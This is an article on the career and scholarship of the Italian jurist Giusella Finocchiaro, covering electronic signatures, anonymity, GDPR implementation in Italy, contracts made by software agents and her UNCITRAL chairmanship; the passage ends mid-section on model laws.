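# Giusella Finocchiaro: Career and Work in Internet Law, Private Law and AI Regulation

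## Education, university posts and law practice

Giusella Dolores Finocchiaro (born 1964) is an Italian jurist who works on internet, personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) law. She is a full professor at the University of Bologna and founded Studio Legale Finocchiaro, a technology law firm with offices in Bologna and Milan. Her official University of Bologna profile, *Giusella Dolores Finocchiaro*, lists her field as "Internet and Artificial Intelligence Law" and private law. According to the profile, she is a standing member of the Academy of Sciences of the Institute of Bologna, works with the World Bank as a legal expert, and belongs to two Italian government bodies on AI, one for information and publishing and one for the workplace. She also sits on the board of Unipol, one of Italy's largest insurance groups.

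Outside the university, she is known mainly for two law-making roles. She chaired the working group on electronic commerce of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) from 2014 to 2022. She also chaired the commission at the Italian Ministry of Justice that drafted the rules adapting Italian law to the GDPR, the European Union's regulation on personal data.

Finocchiaro's academic discipline is private law, which governs relations between people and firms, including contracts, property and liability for damage. Since her doctorate, she has worked on private law questions raised by the internet, such as whether two parties have a contract if neither signed a paper document, or who pays when a computer system causes a loss.

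### Training and academic ranks

Finocchiaro graduated in law from the University of Bologna in 1987. She then took a postgraduate diploma there in legal informatics (the use of computers in legal work) and computer law in the academic year 1988-89, followed by a specialisation in administrative law, the law of public bodies, in July 1992. The fullest record of her education is the university's *Curriculum vitæ et studiorum*.

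Finocchiaro earned her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate institution that European states run jointly. She defended her thesis, *Gli atti giuridici elettronici* ("electronic legal acts"; Finocchiaro, 1996), on 24 June 1996. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist and sociologist of law, supervised it. By then she was already working on the subject beyond Italy, since the CV lists her as Italian correspondent from 1994 for a series of European Commission research projects, including DigSig.

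Italian academics of Finocchiaro's generation rose through three permanent ranks, from researcher (*ricercatore*) to associate professor (*associato*) to full professor (*ordinario*). Newly appointed full professors spent their first three years on probation, with the title *straordinario*. Finocchiaro became a researcher in the law faculty on 1 October 1997, associate professor on 1 October 2002, *straordinaria* on 1 October 2005 and full professor on 1 October 2008.

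Unipol's company biography, *Giusella D. Finocchiaro* (2026), lists her as a full professor since 1997. But that was the year of her researcher's post, and the CV is more reliable because it dates each step to the day. According to the law firm's website, she has combined practice with lecturing at Bologna since 1987, the year she graduated. Any teaching that early must have come before she held a permanent post.

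The following research projects from her CV, none of which has AI in its title, give a fair idea of how her interests changed. In 1999 she led a group on the lawfulness of security techniques, within a national project on copyright in software, databases and multimedia. Projects on digital signatures followed in 2000 and 2002-03, then several on anonymity: a comparative study of the right to anonymity on the internet (2005-06), a university project on anonymity and being forgotten online (2006-09), and a unit on anonymity in a nationally funded project from the 2007 call. She later led Bologna's part in ECOSSIAN, a European security project on analysing incidents in control systems, and in 2017 a comparison of e-commerce law in the European Union and China.

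Finocchiaro was scientific director of a master's programme in security and privacy from 2003 to 2007 and joined the board of the doctorate in Law, Science and Technology. Since 2000 she has also taught at Bologna's postgraduate school for the study of public administration. She represents her department in the university's research institute for human-centred AI. In the Academy of Sciences she belongs to the class of moral sciences, which includes the academy's jurists.

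In June 2021 Finocchiaro stood for rector, the elected head of the University of Bologna. None of the four candidates won half of the weighted votes in the first round, according to the university's *L'Alma Mater al voto* (2021), and Finocchiaro went into a run-off against Giovanni Molari, a professor of agricultural mechanics. A professor's or researcher's vote counted in full, a student representative's as 0.39 and an administrative or technical employee's as 0.18. Molari, whose term runs to 2027, won by 1,825.01 weighted votes to 1,274.64, or about 59% to 41%, La Cronaca di Ravenna (2021) reported.

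### Internet law and the title of the chair

On 1 October 2001 Finocchiaro took on her first internet law course, which was part of a degree in internet sciences in the faculty of mathematical, physical and natural sciences. A year later she became an associate professor and taught the same course, although her discipline was private law and her earlier post had been in the law faculty.

This was probably because the science faculty had a degree into which the subject clearly fitted. Students who were going to build and run online services would need to know something about contracts, personal data and copyright, and no other course on their programme would teach it. Law students already studied contract and liability in the ordinary private law course, and in 2001 people could still regard the internet as one more place where the ordinary rules applied.

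In the law faculty, Finocchiaro taught comparative private law from 2001 to 2005, and then a course on the private law of information technology. Since 1 October 2012 she has taught two courses in the law degree, one in private law and one in the law of the internet and social media. She also continued to teach her internet law course for science students, by then part of a degree in computing for management, until 2018.

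The words "artificial intelligence" are a recent addition to her title. In December 2024, her speaker page for the Festival dell'Economia in Trento, *Giusella Finocchiaro*, listed her as professor of "Private Law and Internet Law". In April 2025, the page *Giusella Finocchiaro* from her own firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, gave the same two subjects. In July 2025, *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, a biography on the site of the Italian government's Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria, gave only private law and mentioned the internet and social media course separately.

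By May 2026 the wording included AI. The festival's newer entry, the Festival dell'Economia's *Giusella Finocchiaro*, has "Internet and Artificial Intelligence Law and Private Law". A short Italian biography, the University of Bologna's *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, had the equivalent wording in July 2026. The change therefore probably happened between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, though it could have been somewhat earlier because people are often slow to update such pages.

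AI appeared in the titles of her books before it appeared in the titles of her courses. Her short biography lists *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* ("Artificial intelligence: which rules?", Il Mulino, 2024) and the second edition of *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The law of artificial intelligence", Zanichelli, 2025). For autumn 2024, her University of Bologna page, *Giusella Dolores Finocchiaro*, lists courses in "Internet and Social Media Law" and "Private Law", but no separate course on AI. Her official discipline is still private law, as it was when she became an associate professor in 2002, though its code has changed.

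### The law firm

Finocchiaro is also a practising lawyer, as many Italian law professors are, and can plead before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases. She founded her firm in 2001, the year she began to teach internet law.

According to Unipol's biography, she co-founded a second firm in 2021, DigitalMediaLaws S.r.l., a limited company dealing with new technology, privacy, e-commerce and electronic signatures. For a while she presented her practice under this name. The Fondazione Luigi Einaudi's undated biography, *Giusella Finocchiaro*, describes her as founder and partner of DigitalMediaLaws, "a legal boutique in Milan and Bologna", and does not mention the older firm. It also lists her as current president of a Bologna foundation that she left in June 2023, so it must describe her position before then.

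The practice has since returned to its older name, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the only one used on the festival page of December 2024 and on the firm's website in 2026. The firm's web page *Giusella Finocchiaro* lists the Milan office at the premises of PedersoliGattai, another law firm, and still has one e-mail address at digitalmedialaws.com at the foot. The practice seems to have stopped calling itself DigitalMediaLaws, though the limited company may still exist.

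The firm describes its fields as civil law, information technology law and internet law, and its clients, whom it does not name, as large companies, public bodies, health care providers and consultancies. Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *Advisory services* covers contracts, company policies and *pro veritate* opinions, in which a jurist gives a reasoned view of the law on a disputed point. The firm also represents clients in court, in Italian and international arbitration, and before the authorities for data protection, competition and communications. It also runs training courses.

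The firm's blog now regularly covers AI. A January 2026 post discusses the liability of those who use AI, and a February post discusses an administrative court's judgment on the place of human sensitivity in automated procedures. The blog also still covers data protection, as in an October 2025 post on how the EU's judges define anonymous data.

The firm also promotes its founder's closeness to the people who make the rules. Its website advertises contact with the Italian authorities, government offices and the European Commission, and an "ability to identify and pre-empt policy guidelines and possible regulatory developments", which it credits to work in study committees and working groups. This advertising doesn't prove what happened in any committee, but it does mean that Finocchiaro has a professional stake in some of the rules she has helped to write and now comments on, which is relevant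 when reading her views on regulation.

### Foundation and company posts

Finocchiaro has also held governance posts at foundations and companies. Her longest was as president of the Fondazione del Monte di Bologna e Ravenna, a grant-making foundation with origins in banking, where she served two terms from 2015 to 2023. According to Fondazione del Monte's *la presidente Finocchiaro presenta il bilancio del suo mandato* (2023), the foundation granted nearly 50 million euros to 2,735 projects over those eight years, and its net assets grew from 231 to 240 million euros. Finocchiaro named support for women and education as the main priorities. The foundation also gained accreditation at the United Nations Economic and Social Council and took part in its Commission on the Status of Women's work on how digital technology affects women.

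When she left, Finocchiaro told the newspaper *La Repubblica* in an interview that she would continue working as a digital lawyer and professor and write another book on a digital subject (Bettazzi, 2023, *In otto anni 50 milioni alla città*). Asked whether AI gave her more hope or more fear, she said she expected many benefits, for example in medicine. She thought the risks needed both legal and ethical rules, and that the public needed to learn that what AI systems produce is not necessarily true.

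At Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, the state-controlled institution that invests Italians' postal savings, Finocchiaro sat on the body that supervises safeguards against offences by the company's own people, and chaired it in 2016. From 2016 to 2019 she was one of the company's statutory auditors, who check that the directors follow the law and the by-laws.

Her work in insurance began with a seat on the ethics committee of IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor. In 2022 she became a director of UnipolSai, an insurer in the Unipol group, and in October 2024 she moved to the board of the parent company, now called Unipol Assicurazioni. Shareholders elected her to a new term on 29 April 2025, which lasts until the meeting that approves the accounts for 2027. She was on the winning list, put forward by the members of the main shareholders' agreement. According to Unipol's *Annual report on corporate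 governance and ownership structures* (2026), all 18 candidates on that list took seats, and the nineteenth seat went to the first candidate on a list from institutional investors.

When she accepted the candidacy, Finocchiaro declared herself independent under the Italian corporate governance code, the law on listed companies and the rules for insurers, according to Unipol's *Ordinary and Extraordinary Shareholders' Meeting* (2025). The board made her chair of the remuneration committee, which advises on pay, and a member of the committee on control and risks. She still chaired the remuneration committee in August 2026, according to Unipol's *Board Committees*. Independence here concerns a director's ties to the company and its main shareholders. An independent director of an insurer must still look after its interests, and insurers have a direct interest in who pays for damage, which Finocchiaro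 also writes about as a scholar of AI.

She also holds three smaller board seats, at the Fondo per la Repubblica Digitale, a social enterprise (since 2022), Humanitas University (since 2023) and Meet Digital Communication, another social enterprise (since 2025).

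## Electronic signatures, anonymity and data protection

In the early 1990s an Italian firm could receive an order by computer, but it could not easily prove in court who had sent it. The civil code of 1942 was designed for paper and handwriting. Under Article 2702, a private document is full proof that its statements come from the person who signed it, if that person acknowledges the signature or the law treats it as acknowledged. Under Article 1350, some contracts, such as the sale of a house, are void unless the parties put them in writing. A file on a disk has no handwriting, and anyone can alter it without leaving a visible trace. Lawyers had to decide whether such a file could be a document, and what could replace a handwritten signature.

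Francesco Carnelutti, a leading Italian jurist of the twentieth century, wrote that a document could consist of any material, such as canvas, wax, metal or stone. On that view, it could also consist of bytes. Italy nevertheless adopted a legal definition of the electronic document (*documento informatico*) in 1997, as the digital representation of legally relevant acts, facts or data. Finocchiaro (2018), in *Il contratto nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The contract in the age of artificial intelligence"), argued that the law hardly needed this definition on technical grounds, and that its purpose was cultural, because people were used to thinking of a document as a piece of paper.

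Italian law had no definition of an ordinary document until 2010, when it defined an "analogue document" as any representation that is not digital. Finocchiaro criticises the current wording for digital documents, which follows EU law. It describes an "electronic document that contains" a digital representation, so it mentions the container twice, and a strict reading might exclude a CD-ROM, which stores data optically.

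Her book *I contratti informatici* ("Computer contracts"), part of a treatise on commercial law directed by Francesco Galgano, a private lawyer at Bologna, dates from the same period. A footnote in the 2018 article dates it to 1977, which must be a misprint for 1997, since Finocchiaro was about thirteen in 1977. A different book with the same title came out in 2007. Università di Bologna's *Publications* lists her chapter in that book, which covers electronic signatures as techniques for attributing a declaration to a person. She also wrote a textbook, *Diritto di internet* ("Internet law"), which has the same title as her course.

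### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on two very large numbers, called keys, which a computer generates as a pair. The signer keeps the private key secret, usually on a smart card or a secure server protected by a PIN. The public key is open to everyone. In practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Signing and checking then take four steps:

1. The signer's software reduces the document to a short number, the hash. Changing a single comma produces a different hash.
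2. The card or server applies the private key to the hash. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
3. The recipient's software calculates the hash of the file again and uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature. If the two match, nobody has changed the file since the signing.
4. The recipient checks the certificate, a statement from a certification company that this public key belongs to, say, Maria Rossi. The company has to check Rossi's identity before issuing it.

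Small numbers can show how RSA, a widely used method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of the document is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original hash. If a forger has changed the document and its hash is now 9, the check fails. Anyone can break this key by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

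A successful check shows that somebody used Maria Rossi's private key on exactly this file, but not that Rossi did so, since an assistant may have had the card and PIN. Rossi could deny a pen signature, and the other party would then have to prove it genuine, typically through a handwriting expert. A digital signature has no handwriting to examine, so Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device, and Rossi would have to prove that she didn't.

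Finocchiaro describes this as a move from a model of authorship to a model of responsibility. She cites a 2005 opinion of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on draft laws. The Council wanted to replace the old idea of forgery, which depends on who made the signature, with the question of who is responsible for it. Someone who disowns a digital signature is then disputing the use of the device. This rule is reasonable for a company director who controls a smart card, but harsher on someone who never understood what handing over a PIN could lead to.

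Italian law recognises four kinds of electronic signature, with different weight in court:

| Kind | What it requires | Weight in court |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic | Data attached or linked to other data, which the signer uses to sign | The judge decides case by case, considering security, integrity and whether anyone could have altered the document |
| Advanced | A link to one signer, whom it can identify; signing data under that person's sole control; a way to detect later changes | The same as a signed private document on paper |
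| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a qualified device and a qualified certificate | As for advanced, plus the presumption that the holder used the device; also valid for contracts such as house sales |
| Digital | A qualified signature that uses a public and a private key; the term comes from Italian law and does not appear in eIDAS | The same as qualified |

### The signature as a metaphor

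All four are called "signatures" (*firma*). Finocchiaro's best-known point about them is that calling both pen and electronic signatures by this name is a metaphor, because a pen signature results from a human gesture and an electronic one from a technical procedure. In *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2022) ("The regulation of artificial intelligence"), she traced this theme in her work back to *Firma digitale* ("Digital signature", 2000). Galgano edited that book, a volume of the Scialoja-Branca commentary on the civil code, which is a standard reference work for Italian private lawyers.

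Finocchiaro would keep the "signature" metaphor. Like Galgano, who wrote a book on metaphors in law, she finds it a useful shorthand for the new technique's purpose. It also gave lawmakers a model, since they could apply an existing rule on proof to the new technique. But people who hear the same word assume, almost by instinct, that it refers to the same thing and that the same rules apply. Finocchiaro argued that the law treats an electronic signature *as if* it were a handwritten one, which is different from treating the two as equal, and the metaphor does not express this difference.

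Unlike handwriting, a digital signature depends on a card and PIN that the owner can lend to an assistant, and on a certificate that expires and that its issuer can revoke. In a dispute, the useful evidence would be about who had the card at the time of signing, but a judge who took the signature metaphor literally would look for signs of forged handwriting.

In 2013 Finocchiaro applied the argument to a harder case, in an article on the "so-called" *firma grafometrica*. The customer signs with a stylus on a tablet, and the system records the line together with the pressure, rhythm, speed and acceleration of the hand. Italian banks used it widely for contracts. The bank ends up with a set of measurements linked to a file, even though the customer's hand really does move and the signature at first seems to be no metaphor. Someone who obtained those measurements might attach them to a different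 file. How far a court should trust the signature therefore depends on how well the system protects and links the data, much as with a smart card. The measurements are also biometric data about the customer, so the bank takes on data protection duties that it did not have with ink signatures.

Four years later Finocchiaro and Francesco Delfini, another private law professor, edited a commentary on eIDAS, *Identificazione elettronica e servizi fiduciari per le transazioni elettroniche nel mercato interno* (2017). As well as signatures, the regulation covers national systems for proving identity online. Member states can notify the European Commission of their systems, and once the Commission approves one, the other states must recognise it. No state has to adopt a particular technology. Italy started the notification process for SPID, its public digital identity system, in December 2017.

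eIDAS also changed the basic definition of an electronic signature. Italian law had defined it as data that serve as a method of identification, whereas in eIDAS it is data that the signer uses "to sign". Finocchiaro reads this as giving more weight to the signature as a declaration of consent, with the signer's identity taken for granted. That brings the legal concept closer to the everyday meaning of signing, so the metaphor has become a little more accurate since 2000, at least as regards what a signature is for. In 2021 she returned to the subject with Hu Guiping, in an article that compares the EU, Italian and Chinese rules, according to the later list in Università di Bologna's *Publications*.

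By 2018 Finocchiaro thought the law had removed the obstacles to signing almost anything digitally. The harder problem, which she was also working on at the United Nations, was knowing who was at the other end. She quoted a 1993 *New Yorker* cartoon in which one dog tells another that on the internet nobody knows you're a dog.

### Anonymity as a matter of degree

Her research projects from 2005 to 2009 examined how far people can remain unidentified. In *Anonymity and the Law in Italy*, Finocchiaro (2009) found that Italian law has no general right to anonymity and no general duty to reveal one's identity, only rules for particular situations. A mother may keep her identity out of the birth record, a drug user may enter treatment anonymously, and an author may obtain anonymity by contract. Anonymity is mandatory in organ and bone marrow donation, and in public examinations it protects the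 examiners' impartiality.

These rules are based on the assumption that removing a name makes someone anonymous, which is often untrue of digital data. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, date of birth and sex together could identify about 87% of people in the United States. Finocchiaro and Vishik (2010), in *Law and Technology Anonymity and Right to Anonymity in a Connected World*, concluded that absolute anonymity was no longer realistic. They argued that anonymity comes in degrees and that the same person may be anonymous to one holder of the data but not to another. They proposed measuring these degrees and making relative anonymity a basis for data protection.

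The legal test that goes with this view is reasonableness, a word already used in the title of Finocchiaro's unit in the national project from the 2007 call. Data count as anonymous if identifying the person would take an unreasonable amount of money, time and effort with the technology of the day. An absolute test would instead count data as anonymous only if nobody could ever identify the person by any means. Finocchiaro pointed out that hardly any online data would pass such a test. She also relied on a 2007 opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities treated identifiability as changing with technology.

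Suppose a car-sharing company publishes a month of journeys by 1,000 customers, with places and times but no names. A neighbour knows where Anna lives and works. Forty customers regularly start from her district, and two of them drive to the business park where she works, but only one arrives before eight. The neighbour can use a spreadsheet to find out in an evening where Anna goes on Saturdays, so the data are not anonymous. Now suppose the company publishes only the number of journeys per district and hour. To pick out Anna, the neighbour would have to film the streets or obtain phone records, which would cost far more than the information is worth. These figures are therefore anonymous under the reasonableness test, although cheaper cameras or a leak of phone records could change that.

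The company might instead replace each name with a code and keep the list of codes in a safe. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Finocchiaro stressed that the codes are still personal data because the company can use the list to recover the names. She also stressed that pseudonymisation is a security measure and does not by itself make the processing lawful.

Relative anonymity is a more realistic standard than absolute anonymity, but it is harder to apply. A company has to estimate whether an outsider could identify people from the data, and that estimate can become outdated even if the data don't change. An absolute standard would be simpler, but it would put nearly every statistic about people under data protection law, including many that pose no real danger to anyone.

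The right to be forgotten (*diritto all'oblio*) raises a similar question of degree. Finocchiaro came to it through paper archives. *Accesso agli archivi e tutela della privacy*, which she wrote about a 1999 law on cultural heritage, set the public's interest in historical memory against the individual's interest in confidentiality, and recognized that limits on access could extend to a right to be forgotten. In 2012 she published an article on a right to have information about oneself placed in context. Italy's Court of Cassation addressed that problem the same year, holding that a news story that was true at first becomes partial, and so untrue, if nobody adds how the case ended.

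The EU Court of Justice went further in its *Google Spain* judgment of 13 May 2014, ruling that people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in the results for their name, even if the page is accurate and lawful. The page stays online, but as with anonymity, the law protects the person by making the information harder to find. In an essay that year, Finocchiaro distinguished this right from the older right to be forgotten and asked whether the court had created a new right of personality.

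### The GDPR and accountability

Finocchiaro treats "privacy", like "signature", as one word for several things. In a commentary on Article 1 of the GDPR, she distinguished the right to confidentiality from the right to data protection. The commentary was reprinted in the Scuola superiore della magistratura's *Il trattamento dei dati personali in ambito giudiziario* (2021), a volume for judges on personal data in the courts. The right to confidentiality lets people keep others out of their private affairs. In 1956 the Court of Cassation denied that this right existed, but it recognised it in 1975. The right to data protection lets people control information about themselves, whether or not it is secret. For example, a phone number on a business card is not secret, but its owner can still ask a company to correct it or explain why it has the number. Finocchiaro had already drawn this distinction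 in *Privacy e protezione dei dati personali* (2012), a book on the rules and how to apply them.

According to the commentary, the EU needed a new law partly because the 1995 directive was designed for a single exchange in which a person gives data to an organisation. Smartphones and social networks did not yet exist. On social networks, users share and manage data jointly, and the data circulate worldwide from the start. National laws had also diverged. A directive needs a separate law in every member state, while a regulation applies directly. Finocchiaro reads the GDPR together with eIDAS because both are meant to build trust in online dealings and remove differences between national laws that obstruct a single digital market.

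She edited her first volume on the new law, *Il nuovo Regolamento europeo sulla privacy e sulla protezione dei dati personali* (2017), before the regulation applied, while companies and public bodies were still working out what it would require. Her opening chapter gives an overview, and the other contributors cover separate topics.

The largest change was accountability. The old Italian Privacy Code, in force since 2004, listed minimum security measures, such as passwords of at least eight characters, and ignoring them was a crime. The GDPR has no such list, so a hospital must assess its own risks, choose suitable measures, and be able to show on request that they were suitable and that they work. If a thief steals a laptop full of patient records, the hospital can't defend itself just by showing that the password had eight characters.

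Finocchiaro knew the idea of accountability well before it became law. According to her University of Bologna CV, she sat from 2008 to 2013 on the scientific committee of an international project on accountability-based privacy governance, which a think tank ran with the help of European data protection authorities. Accountability also resembles what she had found in digital signatures, where the person who controls the device is responsible for its use. Its weakness is cost, because a small firm can follow a fixed list of requirements on its own but needs a consultant or a lawyer when it has to assess what is required and prove that it has complied.

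### The ministry's working group and Decree 101/2018

Although the GDPR applies directly, Italy still had to remove conflicting national rules and fill the gaps it leaves to member states. The Minister of Justice appointed a group of experts, chaired by Finocchiaro, on 14 December 2017. The group started work on 4 January 2018, less than five months before the GDPR began to apply.

The group proposed to repeal the Privacy Code entirely and replace it with a new decree of 103 articles. It explained in the *Relazione illustrativa* (2018), the explanatory report on the draft, that most of the Code's provisions conflicted with the GDPR or duplicated it in slightly different words. If a shortened Code survived, people would have to compare at least three texts (the GDPR, what remained of the Code and the new decree) instead of two. The group also thought it misleading to keep the name "code" for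 a text that had lost its central place, and wanted to signal that the law now had a different philosophy.

The legal difficulty was that Parliament had authorised the government to repeal incompatible provisions and to *modify* the Code where necessary, which suggests that it expected the Code to survive. The group replied that Parliament had not named any provision that had to stay, so in theory all of them might have proved incompatible. This is a fair reading of the individual criteria, but it fits less well with the repeated references to modifying the Code.

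Criminal penalties caused a more public dispute. The group wanted to decriminalise unlawful data processing and the failure to take minimum security measures. It thought the courts had rarely applied the offence of unlawful processing, and then often in minor cases. A mild criminal sentence could also block a much larger administrative fine, because the principle of *ne bis in idem* forbids punishing someone twice for the same act.

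Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, said he was "deeply disappointed" with the draft at a conference held by Assonime, an association of Italian companies. According to FIRSTonline, he feared that firms would treat fines as just another item on the balance sheet. Finocchiaro answered that Italian courts had rarely used the criminal penalties and that companies were far more worried about fines of up to 4% of turnover. Neither gave figures in the reported exchange. She was probably right about large companies, for which 4% of turnover is a great deal of money. But a manager who ordered unlawful processing would care about a criminal conviction and may care little about a fine on the company.

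The cabinet gave preliminary approval on 21 March 2018, and in the article she published that spring Finocchiaro still expected the Code to be repealed. The government chose to amend it instead. According to the preamble to the *Decreto legislativo 10 agosto 2018 n. 101* (2018), the data protection authority gave its opinion on 22 May and the cabinet took its final decision on 8 August. The decree came into force on 19 September, almost four months after the GDPR began to apply. It kept the Code as a separate text but repealed most of its old provisions. It also kept unlawful processing as a crime, in a revised form, and added new offences involving data processed on a large scale.

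Andrea Tundo, a labour law researcher, criticised the result in Bollettino ADAPT's *Privacy e GDPR*. Tundo wrote that amending the Code had looked easier but made an already disorderly body of law less coherent, and that the drafting technique changed three times within the decree. Tundo also warned that the same act could now bring both a criminal penalty and a fine, and that the government had exceeded its mandate by legislating on electronic communications, for which the EU was preparing separate rules. The government had no power to issue a corrective decree later. The first two complaints are close to what the group had predicted. The decree was nearer in substance to the group's plan than its form suggests, though, because the GDPR replaced most of the old Code either way.

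Finocchiaro's next two collective works helped readers deal with the overlapping texts. *La protezione dei dati personali in Italia* (2019) treats the GDPR and Decree 101 together, subject by subject, and includes a longer version of her 2017 overview. *Codice della privacy e data protection* (2021), which she edited with Roberto D'Orazio, Oreste Pollicino and Giorgio Resta, is a commentary on individual articles. She wrote the entries on the purpose of the GDPR and on the right to be forgotten. In the entry on purpose, published three years after the GDPR began to apply, she called the regulation an advance on the 1995 directive but already partly inadequate for artificial intelligence.

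## Contracts made by software and United Nations rules on electronic commerce

Finocchiaro was writing about software that acts on its own almost twenty years before she called the GDPR partly inadequate for AI. In 2002 she published a ten-page article in the journal *Contratto e impresa* ("Contract and business") on contracts that people make online through "software agents", programs that look for offers, compare prices and place orders without the owner's approval each time. In its title, she asks whether this is "a false legal problem".

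In the same volume, Giovanni Sartor, a scholar of law and computing, published a longer essay, *Gli agenti software: nuovi soggetti del ciberdiritto* ("Software agents: new subjects of cyberlaw"). In Italian law a "subject" is anyone who can hold rights and duties, so Sartor's title raised the possibility that a program might be one. Finocchiaro cited both works in 2018 in *Il contratto nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, where she rejected legal personhood for software, a view she probably already leaned towards in 2002.

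### Why a program needs no legal personhood

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on robotics referred to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and raised the possibility of giving robots a legal status of their own. Finocchiaro thought that storytelling was misleading lawyers. In her view, people describe AI as if it were human, so they start to call a program a "representative", the civil law term for someone who makes contracts on another's behalf. Since a representative has to be a person in law, they conclude that the program must be one too. She had given a similar warning about the word "signature".

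Her main objection concerns money. Suppose a bakery uses a program that learns from past sales and orders flour by itself. The program orders two tonnes of rye flour from a mill, although the bakery only uses wheat. The bakery sends the flour back, and the mill has wasted 1,500 euros on transport.

If the program is a tool, the order is the bakery's own and the bakery owes the mill 1,500 euros. If the program is a representative, it has presumably exceeded its powers, and under Article 1398 of the civil code it must compensate the mill for relying on the contract. But the program owns nothing, so the mill will be compensated only if somebody, most obviously the bakery, has given the program assets. Finocchiaro concluded that giving programs legal personhood is an elaborate way to reach a result the law can reach directly by holding the user liable.

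Supporters of personhood can fairly reply that the two results match only if the program's assets are large enough. If the bakery had given the program a fund of 1,000 euros, and the law limited claims to that fund, the mill would lose 500 euros. This limit may be the purpose of personhood. Small firms might be more willing to use programs they can't fully predict, and a supplier who could look up the fund in a public register would know the risk beforehand. Roman law had a similar device, the *peculium*, a fund with which an enslaved person could trade. Creditors could generally claim from the owner only up to the value of the fund.

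Finocchiaro did not discuss a capped fund, but her position still seems better for the bakery. A firm that wants to limit its risk can already buy through a limited company or agree on a cap with the mill. A fund for the program would mostly shift losses from the firm that chose the program to a supplier that did not. The case for personhood is stronger when the program has no clear user, for example when it runs on thousands of computers that no single firm controls. A rule that makes "the user" liable may then leave no one liable.

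### Testing the contract step by step

The 2018 article is mostly about smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically. Finocchiaro first asked whether these are contracts at all. An electronic bank transfer is not, because it only carries out the current account contract between the bank and its customer. A smart contract may also only carry out an existing contract, as when the bakery and the mill have signed an agreement and the program pays for each delivery. But if the program chooses the mill and accepts its price, the contract is formed through the program. Only this second case could raise problems for contract law, so she checked whether such a contract has all the elements of an ordinary one.

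Identifying the parties was difficult in practice. There was no shared global standard for online identification, so each large seller had built its own system and customers had to keep many credentials.

The rules on electronic signatures already settled most questions about attributing a party's will, but the legal effect of a click was less settled. Under Article 1341 of the civil code, certain onerous standard terms bind a customer only if the customer approves them specifically and in writing. In 2002 a justice of the peace in Partanna required two clicks. In 2012 a court in Catanzaro struck down a term that let eBay withdraw from its contract with a professional seller, because the seller had accepted everything with a single click. These rulings leave open whether a second click counts as "writing" or whether the customer needs a stronger kind of electronic signature. The EU Court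 of Justice was more lenient in 2015, in a case about a car dealer who bought an electric car online. It held that a click is enough to accept a clause on which court will hear disputes, if the buyer could save and print the text beforehand. But that ruling concerned EU rules on jurisdiction, which differ from Article 1341.

The hardest element was the object, which is what the parties have agreed to exchange. Italian law requires it to be fixed or possible to determine. A buyer who tells a program to purchase at any price between 1 and 10 can easily imagine the result. If the program learns and uses dozens of variables, the buyer may have no idea what the contract will contain.

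In her 1990s book *I contratti informatici*, Finocchiaro argued that the will in such a contract could always be traced to the program's author. She abandoned this view in 2018 because some programs now learn by themselves and make decisions whose causes people don't necessarily understand. She suggested instead that the bakery may have concluded a contract whose object is determinable by means of an AI system, or accepted the risk of contracting through such a system.

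She did not choose between them. The language of risk seems closer to the facts, since nobody at the bakery ever wanted rye flour. It is also stricter, because a party who knowingly took a risk will find it harder to escape the contract by claiming a mistake. She pointed out that the problem is older than computers. In 1901 and 1902, Italian jurists were already writing about contracts made through vending machines, and the better-informed among them assumed that using the machine created a legal transaction.

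Finocchiaro saw little difficulty with requirements of form, because a qualified electronic signature can satisfy even the strictest requirement of writing. Some commentators worried that automatic performance leaves a party no chance to refuse. She answered that payment is a duty anyway, which is why even a debtor without legal capacity can validly pay. She saw more of a problem where someone has two obligations and can meet only one, because the program may take away the choice of which to perform. A transaction may also close so fast that nobody has time to withdraw an offer.

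She concluded that smart contracts require no new legal categories, and complained that people call for a new law whenever something new appears. She thought jurists should interpret the law, not just record it. But she did see a need for new legal models to deal with damage caused by AI and the use of data. Personal data, for instance, are protected as part of someone's personality but also traded as goods, and she thought the law had still not reconciled the two in the year the GDPR began to apply. According to the University of Bologna, she and Chantal Bomprezzi wrote a 2020 article on using blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger, to form smart contracts.

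### Chairing Working Group IV

A purchase from a foreign supplier raises the same questions under two national laws. UNCITRAL works to bring such laws closer together, and its Working Group IV handles electronic commerce. Delegates from the member states usually meet for a week in New York and a week in Vienna each year, and other states and organisations attend as observers.

Finocchiaro joined this work in 1997 as an expert on electronic signatures. She became an Italian delegate in 2011, when the group was just starting up again, and its chair in 2014. UNCITRAL lists no sessions of the group between October 2004 and October 2011.

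The group elects its chair at each session, and it elected Finocchiaro for the April 2019 meeting in New York, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2019). The chair gives delegates the floor, keeps them to the agenda and, because the group works by consensus, judges when they agree enough to move on. The UNCITRAL secretariat prepares the drafts, and the full Commission adopts the final text. The model laws from those years therefore cannot be attributed to Finocchiaro, and outsiders can hardly tell how much she influenced any clause.

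In April 2019, delegates discussing draft rules on digital identity disagreed about whether the rules should cover the identity of physical and digital things. Some argued that only persons can have rights and duties, so identifying a thing means identifying its owner. Others replied that things are increasingly important in trade, and that one can identify a thing without treating it as a legal person. The group deleted the paragraph on things and agreed to return to the question when it discussed trust services, such as electronic signatures and time stamps. The dispute was similar to the debate about software agents, but it concerned only the scope of a draft.

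### The model laws of 2017 and 2022

A model law is a template that states may copy, change or ignore. The oldest of the group's model laws, on electronic commerce, dates from 1996, and UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on it or influenced by it. The most recent is the Marshall Islands, which passed its law in 2025.

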